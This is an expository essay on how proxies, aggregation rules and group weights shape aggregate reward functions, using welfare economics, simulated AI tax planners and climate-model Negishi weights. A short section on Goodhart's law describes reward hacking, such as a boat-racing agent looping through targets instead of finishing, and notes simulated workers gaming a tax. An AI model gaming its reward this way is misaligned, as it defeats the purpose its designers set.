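# Convenient proxies and group weights in aggregate reward functions for AI

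## Background: proxies, aggregation rules and weights

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or action, and developers train or instruct an AI system to make that number as large as possible. Some reward functions concern a single task, such as winning a game. Others have to represent the interests of many people, as when a program sets taxes for a simulated economy or decides which patients get extra care. Such a function combines facts about many people's lives into one number. The methods for doing this come largely from welfare economics, the branch of economics that evaluates outcomes for a whole society, though an engineer can write a reward function without having studied the subject.

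The true objective is what the designers or the people affected want, whether or not anyone can measure it. Well-being and health are hard to measure directly, so designers usually substitute a proxy, which is a measurable quantity such as consumption, medical spending or clicks. The proxy may track the true objective poorly. Even a good proxy can mislead if the rule for combining its values across people ranks a plainly worse outcome above a better one. In either case, a system that maximises the resulting reward function will pursue the worse outcome.

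### Four choices in any aggregate reward

Designers of an aggregate reward decide what to measure for each person, how to combine the measurements, how heavily to weight each person or group, and whom to count. The simplest case is a weighted sum,

R = Σ wᵢ · mᵢ, over every person i in the set S,

where mᵢ is the measurement for person i, wᵢ is that person's weight, and S is the set of people who count. The summation sign is the aggregation rule, meaning the way in which many values become one number. Someone who writes only "maximise total consumption" has still made all four choices: the measurement is consumption, the rule is a sum, every weight is 1, and S is whoever happens to be in the data.

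A group weight is a factor that multiplies a group's values before the rule combines them. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, give an example from programs that allocate a scarce resource, such as help from a health service. A language model writes the reward function from a plain English request to prioritise people with feature A = 0 and people with feature B = 1. Let s be 1 when a person is in a good state and 0 otherwise. One defensible reading of the request is s·(1 − A) + s·B, which gives a reward of 2 for a person in a good state with both features and 1 for a person in a good state with only one. Another is s·(1 − A)·B, which gives 1 for a person in a good state with both features and 0 for everyone else, so the planner has no reason to allocate any of the resource to people with only one feature.

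A group can also have an implied weight, which nobody chose but which results from the proxy, the data or the aggregation rule. In a simulation by Verma and colleagues, a language model picked a reward function for a request to prioritise low-income people. The function raised those people's utility but lowered the utility of highly educated people, whom the request had not mentioned. The highly educated had therefore received a lower implied weight. Correlations between features can produce such shifts.

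### Sums, averages, minimums and the power means

In economics, a social welfare function is a rule for aggregating the well-being of a society's members. The sum adds everyone's values. The average divides that sum by the number of people, so the two rules give identical rankings when the number of people is fixed but can disagree when it changes. The minimum is the value for the worst-off person, and economists often name this rule after the philosopher John Rawls.

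One formula connects the average to the minimum. For n people with positive values x₁ to xₙ, the power mean with parameter p is

Mₚ = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the n-th root of the product of all the values. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. Lowering p gives low values more influence over the result. In Verma and colleagues' system, the user picks a value of p no greater than 1, which is then used to select among candidate reward functions. The scores being combined are for the clauses of a request, not for people. When the values do belong to people, p should not exceed 1 because, above that, taking from a poor person and giving to a rich one raises the mean.

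### Diminishing marginal utility and transfers

An extra unit of consumption usually does more for a person who has little than for a person who has plenty. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility. *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes* (Dalton, 1920) assumes that the welfare of different people can be added together, that income produces welfare in the same way for everybody, and that each further unit of income adds less welfare than the one before. It concludes that, under these assumptions, dividing a fixed income equally among a fixed number of people maximizes their total welfare.

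Quantifying this requires a curve relating income to welfare. Dalton started from Bernoulli's hypothesis that equal proportional increases in income above bare subsistence add equal amounts to welfare, which makes welfare the logarithm of income plus a constant. The slope of the natural logarithm at consumption x is 1/x, so at the margin a unit adds a hundred times as much welfare for someone consuming 1 as for someone consuming 100. Moving 10 units from the richer person to the poorer lowers the richer person's log consumption by about 0.11 and raises the poorer person's by about 2.40. Dalton thought the logarithm assigns too much welfare to large incomes. He preferred a curve with a ceiling, c − 1/x, and admitted that nobody knew the real relation precisely.

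A logarithm in a reward function may express a claim about measurement, that people's well-being rises with the logarithm of their consumption. Or it may belong to the aggregation rule, as it can for prioritarians, who hold that a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, describes their view as the sum of a concave transform of well-being, which means that high values are flattened before they are added up. The arithmetic can be identical in both cases, but evidence on how people fare at different incomes can test only the claim about measurement.

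Dalton also stated a test that requires no exact curve. Building on Arthur Pigou's work, he held that a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one reduces inequality, provided that it does not more than reverse their positions. The effect is greatest when the transfer equals half the gap, which leaves the two equal. Economists now use this Pigou–Dalton principle to test social welfare functions. A rule passes in the strict sense if every such transfer improves the outcome, and in the weak sense if none makes it worse. A sum of logarithms passes the strict test, while a sum of squares fails both. A plain sum passes only the weak test because these transfers leave it unchanged. The minimum also passes only the weak test, because it does not change when neither person in the transfer is the worst off.

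Dalton pointed out that the principle applies narrowly. It can compare two outcomes only when both have the same total and the same number of people, and sometimes not even then.

### Ten people, three outcomes

Suppose a society of ten people has three possible outcomes. In X, two people consume 100 units each and the other eight consume 1 each. In Y, all ten consume 20 each. In Z, the two still consume 100 each, but the other eight are gone. Most people would presumably choose Y. The rules give the following values.

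| Rule | X | Y | Z | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 208 | 200 | 200 | X |
| Average of those present | 20.8 | 20 | 100 | Z |
| Minimum of those present | 1 | 20 | 100 | Z |
| Sum of natural logarithms | 9.2 | 30.0 | 9.2 | Y |
| Average of natural logarithms | 0.9 | 3.0 | 4.6 | Z |
| Average of the two groups' means | 50.5 | 20 | 100 (one group left) | Z |

X's total is higher than Y's by 8 units, or 4 per cent. A human reader might treat so small a difference as a tie and look at the distribution instead, but a maximiser chooses the option with the higher total regardless of the margin.

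Using the average instead of the sum makes matters worse. When the eight poorest people disappear, the average rises from 20.8 to 100 and the minimum from 1 to 100, although nobody consumes more. Both results depend on whom the function counts. If the eight stay in the calculation with a consumption of 0, the average of Z drops to 20 and its minimum to 0. The minimum then ranks Y first, while the average again ranks X first.

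Choosing a different power mean helps with only part of this. The mean for X falls from 20.8 at p = 1 to 2.5 at p = 0 and about 1.2 at p = −1, while the mean for Y stays at 20. Y ranks above X once p drops below roughly 0.97, so giving slightly more weight to low values is enough to reverse their order. But Z scores 100 at every p, since any mean of equal values is that value. No choice of p can bring Z below Y as long as the function leaves out the missing people.

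Averaging the group means gives each group equal weight, which may look fair to both, but it gives people unequal weight when the groups differ in size. In X, the two rich people have a mean of 100 and the other eight have a mean of 1, so the average of the group means is 50.5. X's lead over Y grows from 0.8 to 30.5. Each rich person now carries a quarter of the total weight and each of the other eight a sixteenth, so a rich person counts four times as much as a poor one, though nobody intended this.

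The sum of logarithms is the only rule in the table that ranks Y first. It scores Y about 20.7 above X whatever the unit of consumption, because changing the unit adds the same constant to both totals. Its ranking of Y above Z does depend on the unit, because the two outcomes contain different numbers of people and the constant no longer cancels. If consumption is counted in hundreds, Z scores 0, Y about −16.1 and X about −36.8, so Z comes first. The choice of unit fixes the level of consumption at which a person adds nothing to the total. If that level is above about 13.4 of the original units, the rule ranks Z, where the eight people are gone, above Y, where they live on 20. In the table the level is 1, so the eight people consuming 1 each in X add nothing, and X and Z tie. Even with that unit, a hundred people living on 2 each would score about 69, well above Y.

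The Pigou–Dalton principle cannot rank the three outcomes by itself either, because no two of them share both a total and a head count. It does apply to X and Y after a small adjustment. If each of the rich pair in X loses 4 units, they have 96 each and the total falls to 200. If each of them then gives up a further 76 and each of the other eight receives 19, the result is Y. This second step consists only of transfers, so the principle ranks Y above the adjusted X. It does not determine whether the 8 units removed at the start would have been worth keeping.

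No single fix removes every absurd ranking. Taking the logarithm corrects for counting a unit the same for a rich person as for a poor one, but the average can still rise when people vanish. Counting the missing people fixes that, but the average then returns to X.

### Harsanyi's argument for weighted sums

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding individual utilities in 1955. Its premises concern lotteries, meaning outcomes that come with probabilities. The first premise is that each person's ranking of lotteries and the overall ranking obey expected utility theory, which gives every outcome a utility number and ranks lotteries by the probability-weighted average of those numbers. The second, ex ante Pareto, is that if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is better for someone. It follows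 that the overall ranking is given by a weighted sum of individual utilities. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) shows why with an example. In one lottery, a coin toss decides whether Ann and Bob both get the fruit they like or both get the fruit they like least. In another, the toss decides which one of them gets the good fruit while the other gets the bad. Each person faces the same even chance in both lotteries, so by ex ante Pareto the lotteries are equally good. If the value of both getting the bad fruit is set at zero, half the value of both doing well must equal half the value of Ann alone doing well plus half the value of Bob alone doing well. The value of both doing well is therefore the sum of the values of each doing well alone.

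The theorem does not support the sum in the table's first row, which adds consumption rather than utility. It also does not apply to Z, because the theorem, as Greaves presents it, assumes a fixed population.

The theorem also does not determine the weights. Harsanyi acknowledges this in the notes to *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), and adds that ruling out negative weights requires a further postulate. With the logarithm as everyone's utility, a designer who gives each of the two rich people more than about 7.4 times the weight of each of the others ranks X above Y again and still satisfies every premise.

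Equal weights don't solve the problem, because utilities of this kind have no common unit. If all of Ann's utility numbers are doubled, they still describe her preferences equally well, but her influence on the total doubles. Somebody has to decide how a gain for Ann compares with a gain for Bob, because their choices between lotteries don't determine this. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi therefore established at most a weighted form of the utilitarian view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being.

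Critics also dispute whether the numbers measure well-being at all. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that utilities derived from choices under risk need not be proportional to how well a life goes. Greaves replies that talk of "well-being" never had a scale precise enough to distinguish the two, which makes the dispute verbal. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) give a more formal defence in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*. They start from an independent utilitarian ranking of outcomes without risk and show that an observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions must use a weighted variant of the same sum, but somebody still has to supply the weights. Other critics reject the premises. For instance, people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to doubt ex ante Pareto.

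### Goodhart's law, reward hacking and two kinds of fault

A measure can become less reliable when a person or system tries to raise it. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in the United Kingdom, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The most quoted wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in a 1997 article on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's law is better read as a tendency than as the strict rule in her version, since some targets remain informative for a long time.

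Reward hacking, or specification gaming, occurs when a trained system scores highly on its stated reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. In a standard example from 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent learned to loop through the same three targets because this scored more than finishing the race.

The ten people and the boat are examples of different faults. Total consumption ranks outcomes badly even if no system optimises it. The game's score is presumably a fair guide to ordinary play, where people who race well also collect points, but it fails once an agent searches widely enough to find a way of playing that no ordinary racer would bother with.

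Strictly, the score as written also ranks circling above finishing. The cases differ in whether a person would think to compare the badly ranked outcomes in advance, or only a search would turn them up. To catch the first kind of bad ranking, a designer can list a few outcomes, compute their scores and check the order. The boat's score would probably pass that test, unless the designer happened to think of the loop. Catching it requires a separate check on the true objective as the proxy rises, because the two may rise together for a while before they diverge. Pushing a proxy past the point where the true objective stops improving and starts to fall is called over-optimisation, and there are theorems about when it can happen.

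A single reward can have both faults. Total consumption ranks X above Y, and if the system measures consumption from spending records, an optimiser may also find ways to raise the recorded figures without improving what anyone eats.

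## Total income as the reward of a simulated tax planner

Tax policy is a natural test for an aggregate reward because a tax changes both how much people produce and who ends up with it. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) describes a small simulated economy in which some programs act as workers and another, the planner, sets their income tax. The planner's reward can be any measure of social welfare, and the simplest is total income.

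### The simulated economy

Four workers move around a grid and gather wood and stone. Building a house uses up one unit of each and pays the builder between 11.3 and 22.2 coins, depending on skill. Workers can also sell wood and stone to one another. A run lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax periods. At the start of each period, the planner picks a marginal rate (the share it takes of each further coin) for each of seven income brackets. At the end of the period, it collects the tax and divides the revenue equally among the workers.

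The workers and the planner both learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. A worker's reward is the change in its own utility, which rises with its coins at a diminishing rate and falls with its labour. The planner's reward is the change in social welfare. The planner can see what the workers own and trade but not how skilled they are. Learning at two levels is unstable because each new tax schedule changes which work is worth doing, which in turn changes what the schedule achieves. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the workers without taxes first, then introduced taxes and gradually raised the maximum rate from 10 to 100 per cent.

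The workers learned to specialise. Those with little building skill stopped building and sold materials to the best builder. Without taxes, the workers' incomes became very unequal.

### What total income ranks first

If the planner's reward were the total number of coins, which Zheng and colleagues call productivity, redistribution would not increase it, because paying the revenue back leaves the total unchanged. The taxes that fund redistribution would reduce it by discouraging work. Of the four tax systems Zheng and colleagues compared, the free market, which has no taxes, had the highest productivity. A planner rewarded for total income would therefore choose it over the other three, however wide the gap between rich and poor workers.

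Total income doesn't measure how evenly coins are distributed. Four workers with 10, 20, 30 and 100 coins score 160 and rank above four workers with 30, 30, 30 and 40, who score 130. Total income also leaves out effort, since a coin counts the same whether it took one step of work or fifty to earn.

Dividing all income equally, the opposite extreme, doesn't work either. When Zheng and colleagues tried it, they got almost perfect equality but very low productivity.

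### Equality times productivity

The planner's main reward in the study was equality multiplied by productivity. Equality here comes from the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality built from the gaps between every pair of people. For N workers with coins x₁ to x_N and a total of T,

gini = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2N·T).

The index is 0 when everyone has the same amount. When one worker has everything it reaches its maximum, which is (N − 1)/N and not 1. Zheng and colleagues correct for this by scaling:

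equality = 1 − gini · N/(N − 1).

Equality then runs from 0 to 1. When we multiply it by T, the T in the denominator of the Gini index cancels. The double sum counts each pair twice, which cancels the 2. What remains is

equality × productivity = T − D/(N − 1),

where D is the sum of all the pairwise gaps, with each pair counted once.

Now put the workers in order from poorest (rank 1) to richest (rank N). The worker at rank k has more than k − 1 others and less than N − k others, so this worker's income enters D with the factor (k − 1) − (N − k), or 2k − N − 1. Its weight in the whole expression is therefore

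1 − (2k − N − 1)/(N − 1) = 2(N − k)/(N − 1).

So the product is a weighted sum of incomes, with weights that depend only on rank. With four workers the weights are 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0, from the lowest income to the highest. With two workers they are 2 and 0, so the product is twice the lower income and ranks outcomes the same way the minimum does. The table shows how much one more coin adds to the score under several rules when there are four workers and the coin doesn't change their order.

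| Who gets the coin | Total income | Equality × productivity | Same product, Gini index not scaled | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | 1 | 2 | 1.75 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 1.33 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Third | 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Richest | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The product gives 66.7 for the workers with 10, 20, 30 and 100 coins and 120 for those with 30, 30, 30 and 40, so it reverses the ranking by total income. It also passes the strict form of the transfer test, since a poorer worker always has a higher weight than a richer one. But the size of the income gap doesn't affect the weights, so moving a coin from one worker to the next poorer one adds 2/3 to the score whether they are 20 coins apart or 2,000.

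### Is a weight of zero on the richest worker a fault?

An extra coin for the richest worker raises the total by 1 but widens three gaps by 1 each, and these effects cancel exactly. The worker's earnings can still raise the planner's reward indirectly, because the tax on them is shared among everyone and because this worker, the best builder, is also the main buyer of wood and stone. In a revised version of *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) found that a higher tax rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins, which only the best builder earned, lowered the incomes of the two least skilled workers because the builder bought less and prices fell.

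Some people would choose the zero deliberately. The study's main comparison is a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001, which sets the marginal rate at each income level to

τ = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a·e).

Here G is the social weight on people who earn more than that level, a describes how quickly incomes thin out above it, and e is the elasticity, or how strongly people's income responds to the share they keep. Someone who thinks another coin for the very rich has no social value sets G to zero at the top. The formula then gives 1/(1 + a·e), the rate that raises the most revenue from them. Setting G to zero is a familiar position on taxing the rich, and the 2020 paper accepts that such weights "encode a social choice".

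The objection to the zero weight is that wasting the richest worker's income doesn't lower the score. If 70 of that worker's 100 coins vanish, leaving incomes of 10, 20, 30 and 30, the score is still 66.7. The rule never rewards destruction for its own sake, but a planner choosing between two tax schedules that differ only in this loss would have no reason to pick the less wasteful one.

The richest worker's weight of zero also depends on two details that have little to do with anyone's view of the rich. The first is the factor N/(N − 1), which makes the index run from 0 to 1. Without it, the richest of four workers would have a weight of 1/4. The second is the number of workers. Zheng and colleagues gave their four workers the average skills of four quarters of a skill distribution, so the best builder stands for the top quarter of earners, which gets a weight of zero. In an economy of 100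 workers, the same formula would give the top quarter an average weight of about 0.24. Probably no one meant the social value of a rich person's income to change with the size of the simulation. A designer who wants a zero can write the rank weights down directly, so that other people can see and dispute them.

### Utilities weighted by inverse income

The other objective in the study is a sum of the workers' utilities, each weighted in inverse proportion to the worker's income. Unlike the product, it takes labour into account. Zheng and colleagues called it "utilitarian" in 2021, although their 2020 paper had reserved that name for equal weights. The main text of the 2021 version bases the weights on income before tax, but its methods section bases them on the coins a worker holds and scales them to add up to 1.

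The utility curve already favours the poor, and these weights favour them further. With the curve used in 2021, an extra coin is worth about 2.9 times as much to one worker as to another who has a hundred times as many coins. If we hold the inverse-income weights fixed, they raise this ratio to about 288.

But a worker's weight falls as its income rises, which can produce a perverse ranking. Two workers who have done the same amount of work, one with 10 coins and the other with 200, score about 9.6 under the definition in the methods section, leaving out the disutility of labour. If the richer worker's holding rises to 1,000 and nothing else changes, the score drops to about 8.9. The richer worker is better off and the poorer one is no worse off, but more of the weight has moved to the poorer worker's low utility. Raising the richer worker's holding lowers the score once the poorer worker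 has less than about 9 per cent of what the richer one has. Equality times productivity gives 20 in both cases. Calculating the weights once from a reference distribution of incomes and then holding them fixed would remove the problem.

### How the ranking of tax schedules changes

In the 2020 experiments, the learned schedule produced 11 per cent less productivity (total income) than the free market but 47 per cent more equality. It therefore scored about 31 per cent higher on the product of the two (1.47 × 0.89 ≈ 1.31). It also scored 16 per cent higher on that product than the next best system, the Saez schedule.

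That last comparison is a little unfair to Saez, whose formula maximises a weighted sum of utilities and not the product, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. The 2021 version is a better test. It used six scenarios, with four or ten workers, trained a separate planner for each objective and gave the Saez formula whichever elasticity worked best for that objective. In the main layout with four workers, the learned schedule beat Saez by over 12 per cent on the product and over 8 per cent on inverse-income utility. With ten workers the margins were 8.6 and 2 per cent. (The percentages for utility need some caution, since adding a constant to everyone's utility would change them without changing any ranking.)

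The ranking of the two conventional schedules in this economy depended on the objective, even though both objectives look like reasonable ways to care about the poor. On inverse-income utility, the Saez schedule always scored higher than one modelled on the 2018 US federal income tax. On equality times productivity, the federal schedule often scored higher, especially with ten workers.

### What the simulation can and cannot support

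The small size of the simulated economy may exaggerate the learned planner's advantage. Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the Saez formula's shortfall to interactions between workers, which the formula ignores. A standard regression on the simulated data put the elasticity at about 0.87, while the formula worked best with a value of about 3. With only three other workers, one builder's decisions move prices a great deal. The margins were smaller with ten workers, as one would expect if the advantage shrinks in larger economies, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

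Income is also much easier to measure in the simulation than in life. The workers learned to game the tax by alternating between high and low incomes from one period to the next, but they could not hide any income. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) distinguish between gaming and evasion in the journal version of *The AI Economist*, and they say that their conclusions are not meant for the real world. A real planner rewarded on reported income would have to deal with both gaming and evasion.

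The 2020 study also tested one learned schedule on people who played for money on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The researchers turned off trading because no interface for it worked well enough, and scaled the income brackets down by a factor of three. On equality times productivity, the schedule did about as well as Saez and significantly better than the free market. In a second batch of games, it beat all the alternatives on inverse-income utility. This is encouraging because the schedule was learned using only simulated workers. However, the analysis dropped 14 of 125 games because total production was below 1,000 coins. Zheng and colleagues had reason to suspect connection problems and idle players, but productivity is half of the main score, and filtering on it could also remove games in which a tax had discouraged work.

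In their review *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) write that such results are only as valid as the model behind them is plausible. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, lists the reliance on accurate simulators among the limits on what reinforcement learning has achieved in economics. Even with a better simulator, someone would still have to choose the objective.

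### Votes as the reward

One way to avoid choosing a welfare formula is to ask the people affected. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained a system to design a redistribution scheme that people would vote for. In their game, four players receive coins in each of ten rounds. One player gets 10 coins and the other three each get the same smaller amount, except in the equal version, where all four get 10. Each player chooses how much to put into a common fund, the fund grows by 60 per cent, and the scheme divides it among the players.

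Training against live players would have cost too much, so the researchers first trained neural networks to imitate how people had played and voted. They then used reinforcement learning to search for the scheme that won the most votes from these simulated players. New groups of people played under both the learned scheme and a rival one, then voted for the one they wanted to play again.

The learned scheme won 66 per cent of the votes against equal shares and 61 per cent against a rule that returned to each player the proceeds of their own contribution. It won 54.5 per cent against its closest rival, a rule that paid players according to the fraction of their coins they had contributed. When the starting amounts were most unequal, it won 47.4 per cent against that rule, which is not reliably different from half. The learned scheme also rewarded contributions relative to what a player had,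 but it returned almost nothing to players who put in less than about half of their coins. It also beat human referees whom the researchers had trained and paid according to the votes they won.

A vote count gives each player a weight of 1 and ignores how much each one gains or loses. If a scheme gives three players one extra coin each and takes thirty from the fourth, a reward based on self-interested votes favours it by three to one. Something similar happened when Koster and colleagues replaced the imitated people with simulated players who only maximised their own returns. When starting amounts were unequal, the resulting scheme paid mainly the three poorer players. When real people played under it, the richest player soon stopped contributing and the whole group earned less. Overall, 57 per cent preferred the scheme trained on imitated people.

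The richest player had some protection because the others needed that player's contributions, but a minority with nothing to withhold would have none. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest building protections for minorities into the objective, much as laws protect them. They also point out that the disadvantaged are always the majority in their game, which makes the problem less acute for the question they studied.

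A later simulation, *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), produced the case they were worried about. It used language models as both the workers and the tax planner, and in some runs the workers elected the planner each year. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other, and the third's utility ended up about 25 per cent lower than theirs.

### Objectives in work since 2025

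Outside the elections, Karten and colleagues reward their planner with the sum of each worker's utility divided by that worker's income before tax. This is close to the inverse-income objective of 2021, except that the formula doesn't scale the weights to add up to 1. Read literally, it could reward a planner for making the whole society poorer, because utility grows more slowly than income, so the ratio can fall as everyone gets richer. For example, if the curvature parameter of their utility curve is 0.5 and we leave out taxes and the cost of labour, a worker with an income of 100 adds 0.18 to the score, while one with an income of 10,000 adds about 0.02.

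Their planner does not seem to have found this. In the runs they describe, incomes before tax stayed stable and people kept working. In the version with seven tax brackets, the planner's schedule scored 93 per cent higher than the US federal one, and a Saez-style search starting from the planner's solution scored 114 per cent higher. But the planner was a fairly small language model that adjusted the rates by at most 20 points at a time, and a stronger optimiser might search more widely.

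Recent papers also still use equality times productivity. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) tests a new training method in the AI Economist environment and uses the product as its indicator of overall social welfare. One competing method scored lower on the product because it lost too much productivity in pursuing equality. *TaxAgent* (2025) describes another tax planner based on a language model and also evaluates its results by equality and productivity. It reports a better outcome than the Saez system because equality rose without much loss of output. When such studies use the product to report an improvement in social welfare, they are also weighting incomes by rank, with zero weight on the highest.

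## Regional weights in models that maximise world consumption

A reward of equality times productivity gives the highest earner a weight of zero. Economists who model climate policy have often done the opposite, giving a person's welfare more weight the richer their region is. Their models search for the policy with the highest score without learning from experience, but the weights affect that search as much as they would affect a trained planner.

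### How a climate-economy model picks a policy

Integrated assessment models combine a simple economy with a simple climate. In RICE, a widely used one, twelve regions produce goods, production releases carbon dioxide, and the warming that follows reduces later production. A region can cut its emissions, which economists call abatement, but this uses up goods that people could have consumed. Lang (2026), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, used a version that covers the years 2005 to 2595. A search algorithm chooses how much each region abates in each period so as to maximise

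W = Σₜ Σᵢ βᵗ · Lᵢₜ · αᵢₜ · u(xᵢₜ).

Here Lᵢₜ is the population of region i at time t, xᵢₜ is its consumption per person, u is utility, β is a discount factor slightly below 1 that gives later welfare less weight, and αᵢₜ is the region's weight. Economists usually report the answer as a carbon price, since a region that faces a price per tonne will cut emissions until cutting another tonne would cost more than the price.

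The modeller has to pick the weights, because leaving α out of the formula sets every weight to 1. If the weights are equal and the model allows any transfer of goods between regions, the optimum goes far beyond climate policy. Marginal utility diminishes, so moving goods from rich regions to poor ones keeps raising the score until consumption per person is the same everywhere.

### Negishi weights

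Modellers stopped these transfers by using a result from the economist Takashi Negishi. He proved that the outcome of a competitive market maximises a weighted sum of utilities if each person's weight is the inverse of their marginal utility, the utility of one more dollar to them.

It is easy to see why the inverse works. If one dollar moves from a rich region N to a poor region S, the weighted sum changes by

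α_S · u′(x_S) − α_N · u′(x_N),

where u′ is marginal utility. For the transfer to make no difference, the two terms must be equal, and for this to hold between every pair of regions each α must be proportional to 1/u′(x). With logarithmic utility, u′(x) is 1/x, so the weight is proportional to consumption per person.

If people consume 50,000 dollars a head in one region and 2,000 in another, the weights under log utility are 25 to 1. A loss of 100 dollars lowers log utility by about 0.002 in the rich region and about 0.05 in the poor one. Multiplying the first figure by 25 gives 0.05, so the two losses count the same, though the match is exact only for very small losses. The utility curve in RICE bends more sharply than the logarithm, with marginal utility proportional to 1/x^1.5, where x is consumption per head, and would give these regions weights of 125 to 1. In Lang's runs, the weight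 of the United States in 2025 is roughly 70 times that of Africa.

Marginal utility depends on consumption, which depends on the policy, so modellers have to find the weights iteratively. Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, describes how the modeller first runs the model without weights or trade, computes the inverse of each region's marginal utility in each period, and then runs the model again with these inverses as fixed weights. Lang repeats the cycle until the weights settle.

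### What the weights do to the ranking of policies

Suppose the two regions have equal populations, and a policy costs each person in the rich region 100 dollars but spares each person in the poor region 90 dollars of climate damage. The policy lowers the score under Negishi weights, because the rich lose more dollars than the poor gain, but raises it under equal weights, because the poor gain about 23 times as much utility as the rich lose. Under equal weights, the policy would raise the score even if it spared each poor person only 5 dollars of damage.

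Within any one period, a Negishi-weighted model gives the highest score to the policy with the largest total consumption, so its objective is the same as that of a tax planner rewarded for total income. A given amount of damage lowers the score equally whether it falls on the United States or on Africa.

Stanton objects that these models still apply diminishing marginal utility across time. They discount the future at a yearly rate of

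r = ρ + η·g,

where ρ is a pure preference for the present, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how fast marginal utility falls as consumption rises. If η is 1.5 and consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, the second term takes 3 percentage points a year off future damage, on the grounds that future people will be richer. The same reasoning would give extra weight to damage suffered by poor people today, but the Negishi weights cancel it. Stanton also complains that technical descriptions tend to speak of equalising the "shadow price of capital", which few policymakers would recognise as a decision to count rich people's welfare for more.

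### Adding up dollars gives the same weights

Nobody needs to have heard of Negishi to use his weights. If a policy changes consumption per person in each region by a small amount Δxᵢ, the weighted sum of utilities changes by

ΔW = Σᵢ Lᵢ · αᵢ · u′(xᵢ) · Δxᵢ.

When αᵢ is 1/u′(xᵢ), it cancels the marginal utility u′(xᵢ) and leaves Σᵢ Lᵢ · Δxᵢ, the total change in dollars. Bressler and Heal (2022), in *Valuing Excess Deaths Caused by Climate Change*, use this equivalence to show that any cost-benefit analysis in unadjusted dollars contains implied weights that favour the rich. The equivalence also limits one of Stanton's suggested remedies, maximising money instead of utility. That would treat time and place consistently, but it would leave the regional weights unchanged unless the modeller added further weights.

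The usual case for adding up dollars is the Kaldor–Hicks test, which a policy passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. Within one country, taxes and later policies may provide some of that compensation. Bressler and Heal argue that such compensation is not credible for climate damage. People who burn fuel get all of the energy but suffer only a small part of the harm, and no world tax authority exists to compensate the others who are harmed.

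If the amount that people will pay to avoid a small risk of death rises in proportion to income, a sum of unadjusted dollars gives one death in Belgium the same weight as 89 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In 1995 a draft chapter for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change valued deaths in developed countries at ten times those in developing countries. India's environment minister called this "absurd and discriminatory", and governments implicitly rejected it in the summary they negotiated. According to Bressler and Heal in 2022, US agencies valued every American death at the same average figure but left other costs and benefits in unadjusted dollars, so their totals used one set of weights for deaths and another for everything else.

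Even an unadjusted sum depends on the exchange rate. Bressler and Heal imagine a policy that brings Germany 1 million euros and costs the Congo 1.5 million euros at purchasing power parity, which accounts for what money buys locally. The policy fails because it lowers the total by half a million euros. At market exchange rates, the Congolese loss is 0.83 million euros, so the policy raises the total and passes.

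### Testing the feasibility defence

Modellers had a practical reason for the weights. No climate treaty will equalise incomes between the United States and Africa, so a model whose optimum does so is little help in deciding how much carbon to cut. Stanton quotes Keller and colleagues, who wrote in 2003 that without the weights climate change would be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment".

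Stanton replies that rich countries already redistribute some income through aid and debt relief, and that the models' optimal policies often require abatement that current technology can't achieve. This is a fair point about consistency, but it doesn't make transfers on that scale more likely. She suggests keeping the weights and explaining them, dropping them and allowing income transfers, maximising money, or using models that don't maximise welfare. She doesn't consider keeping equal weights and forbidding the transfers.

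A ban on transfers limits which outcomes are possible, whereas a weight expresses how much somebody's welfare matters, so a modeller can set one without changing the other, as Lang does. In the 2010 version of RICE that Lang used, goods cannot move between regions, so Negishi weights are not needed to prevent transfers. Negishi weights also make a single worldwide carbon price optimal, which cuts emissions at the lowest cost in dollars. Lang therefore ran the model with equal weights twice, once requiring a single carbon price and once without that requirement. The results below use a pure time preference of 1.5 per cent a year.

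| | Negishi weights | Equal weights, one world price | Equal weights, regional prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon price in 2025, dollars per tonne | 25 | 29 | from 5 (Africa) to 338 (US) |
| Total emissions compared with Negishi | – | about 5% lower | 21% lower |
| Peak warming | 3.00°C | 2.93°C | 2.60°C |

Even with transfers ruled out, the climate question can be answered with equal weights, so feasibility cannot justify unequal ones. The feasibility argument still has some force against the prices in the last column. A price of 338 dollars in the United States and 5 in Africa also shifts much of the burden to the rich, and a treaty on those terms might be as hard to sign as one that moved money directly. Lang considers a single world price an implausible requirement, since carbon prices already differ widely between countries. But a modeller who thinks large price differences are infeasible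 can add a limit on them as a further constraint.

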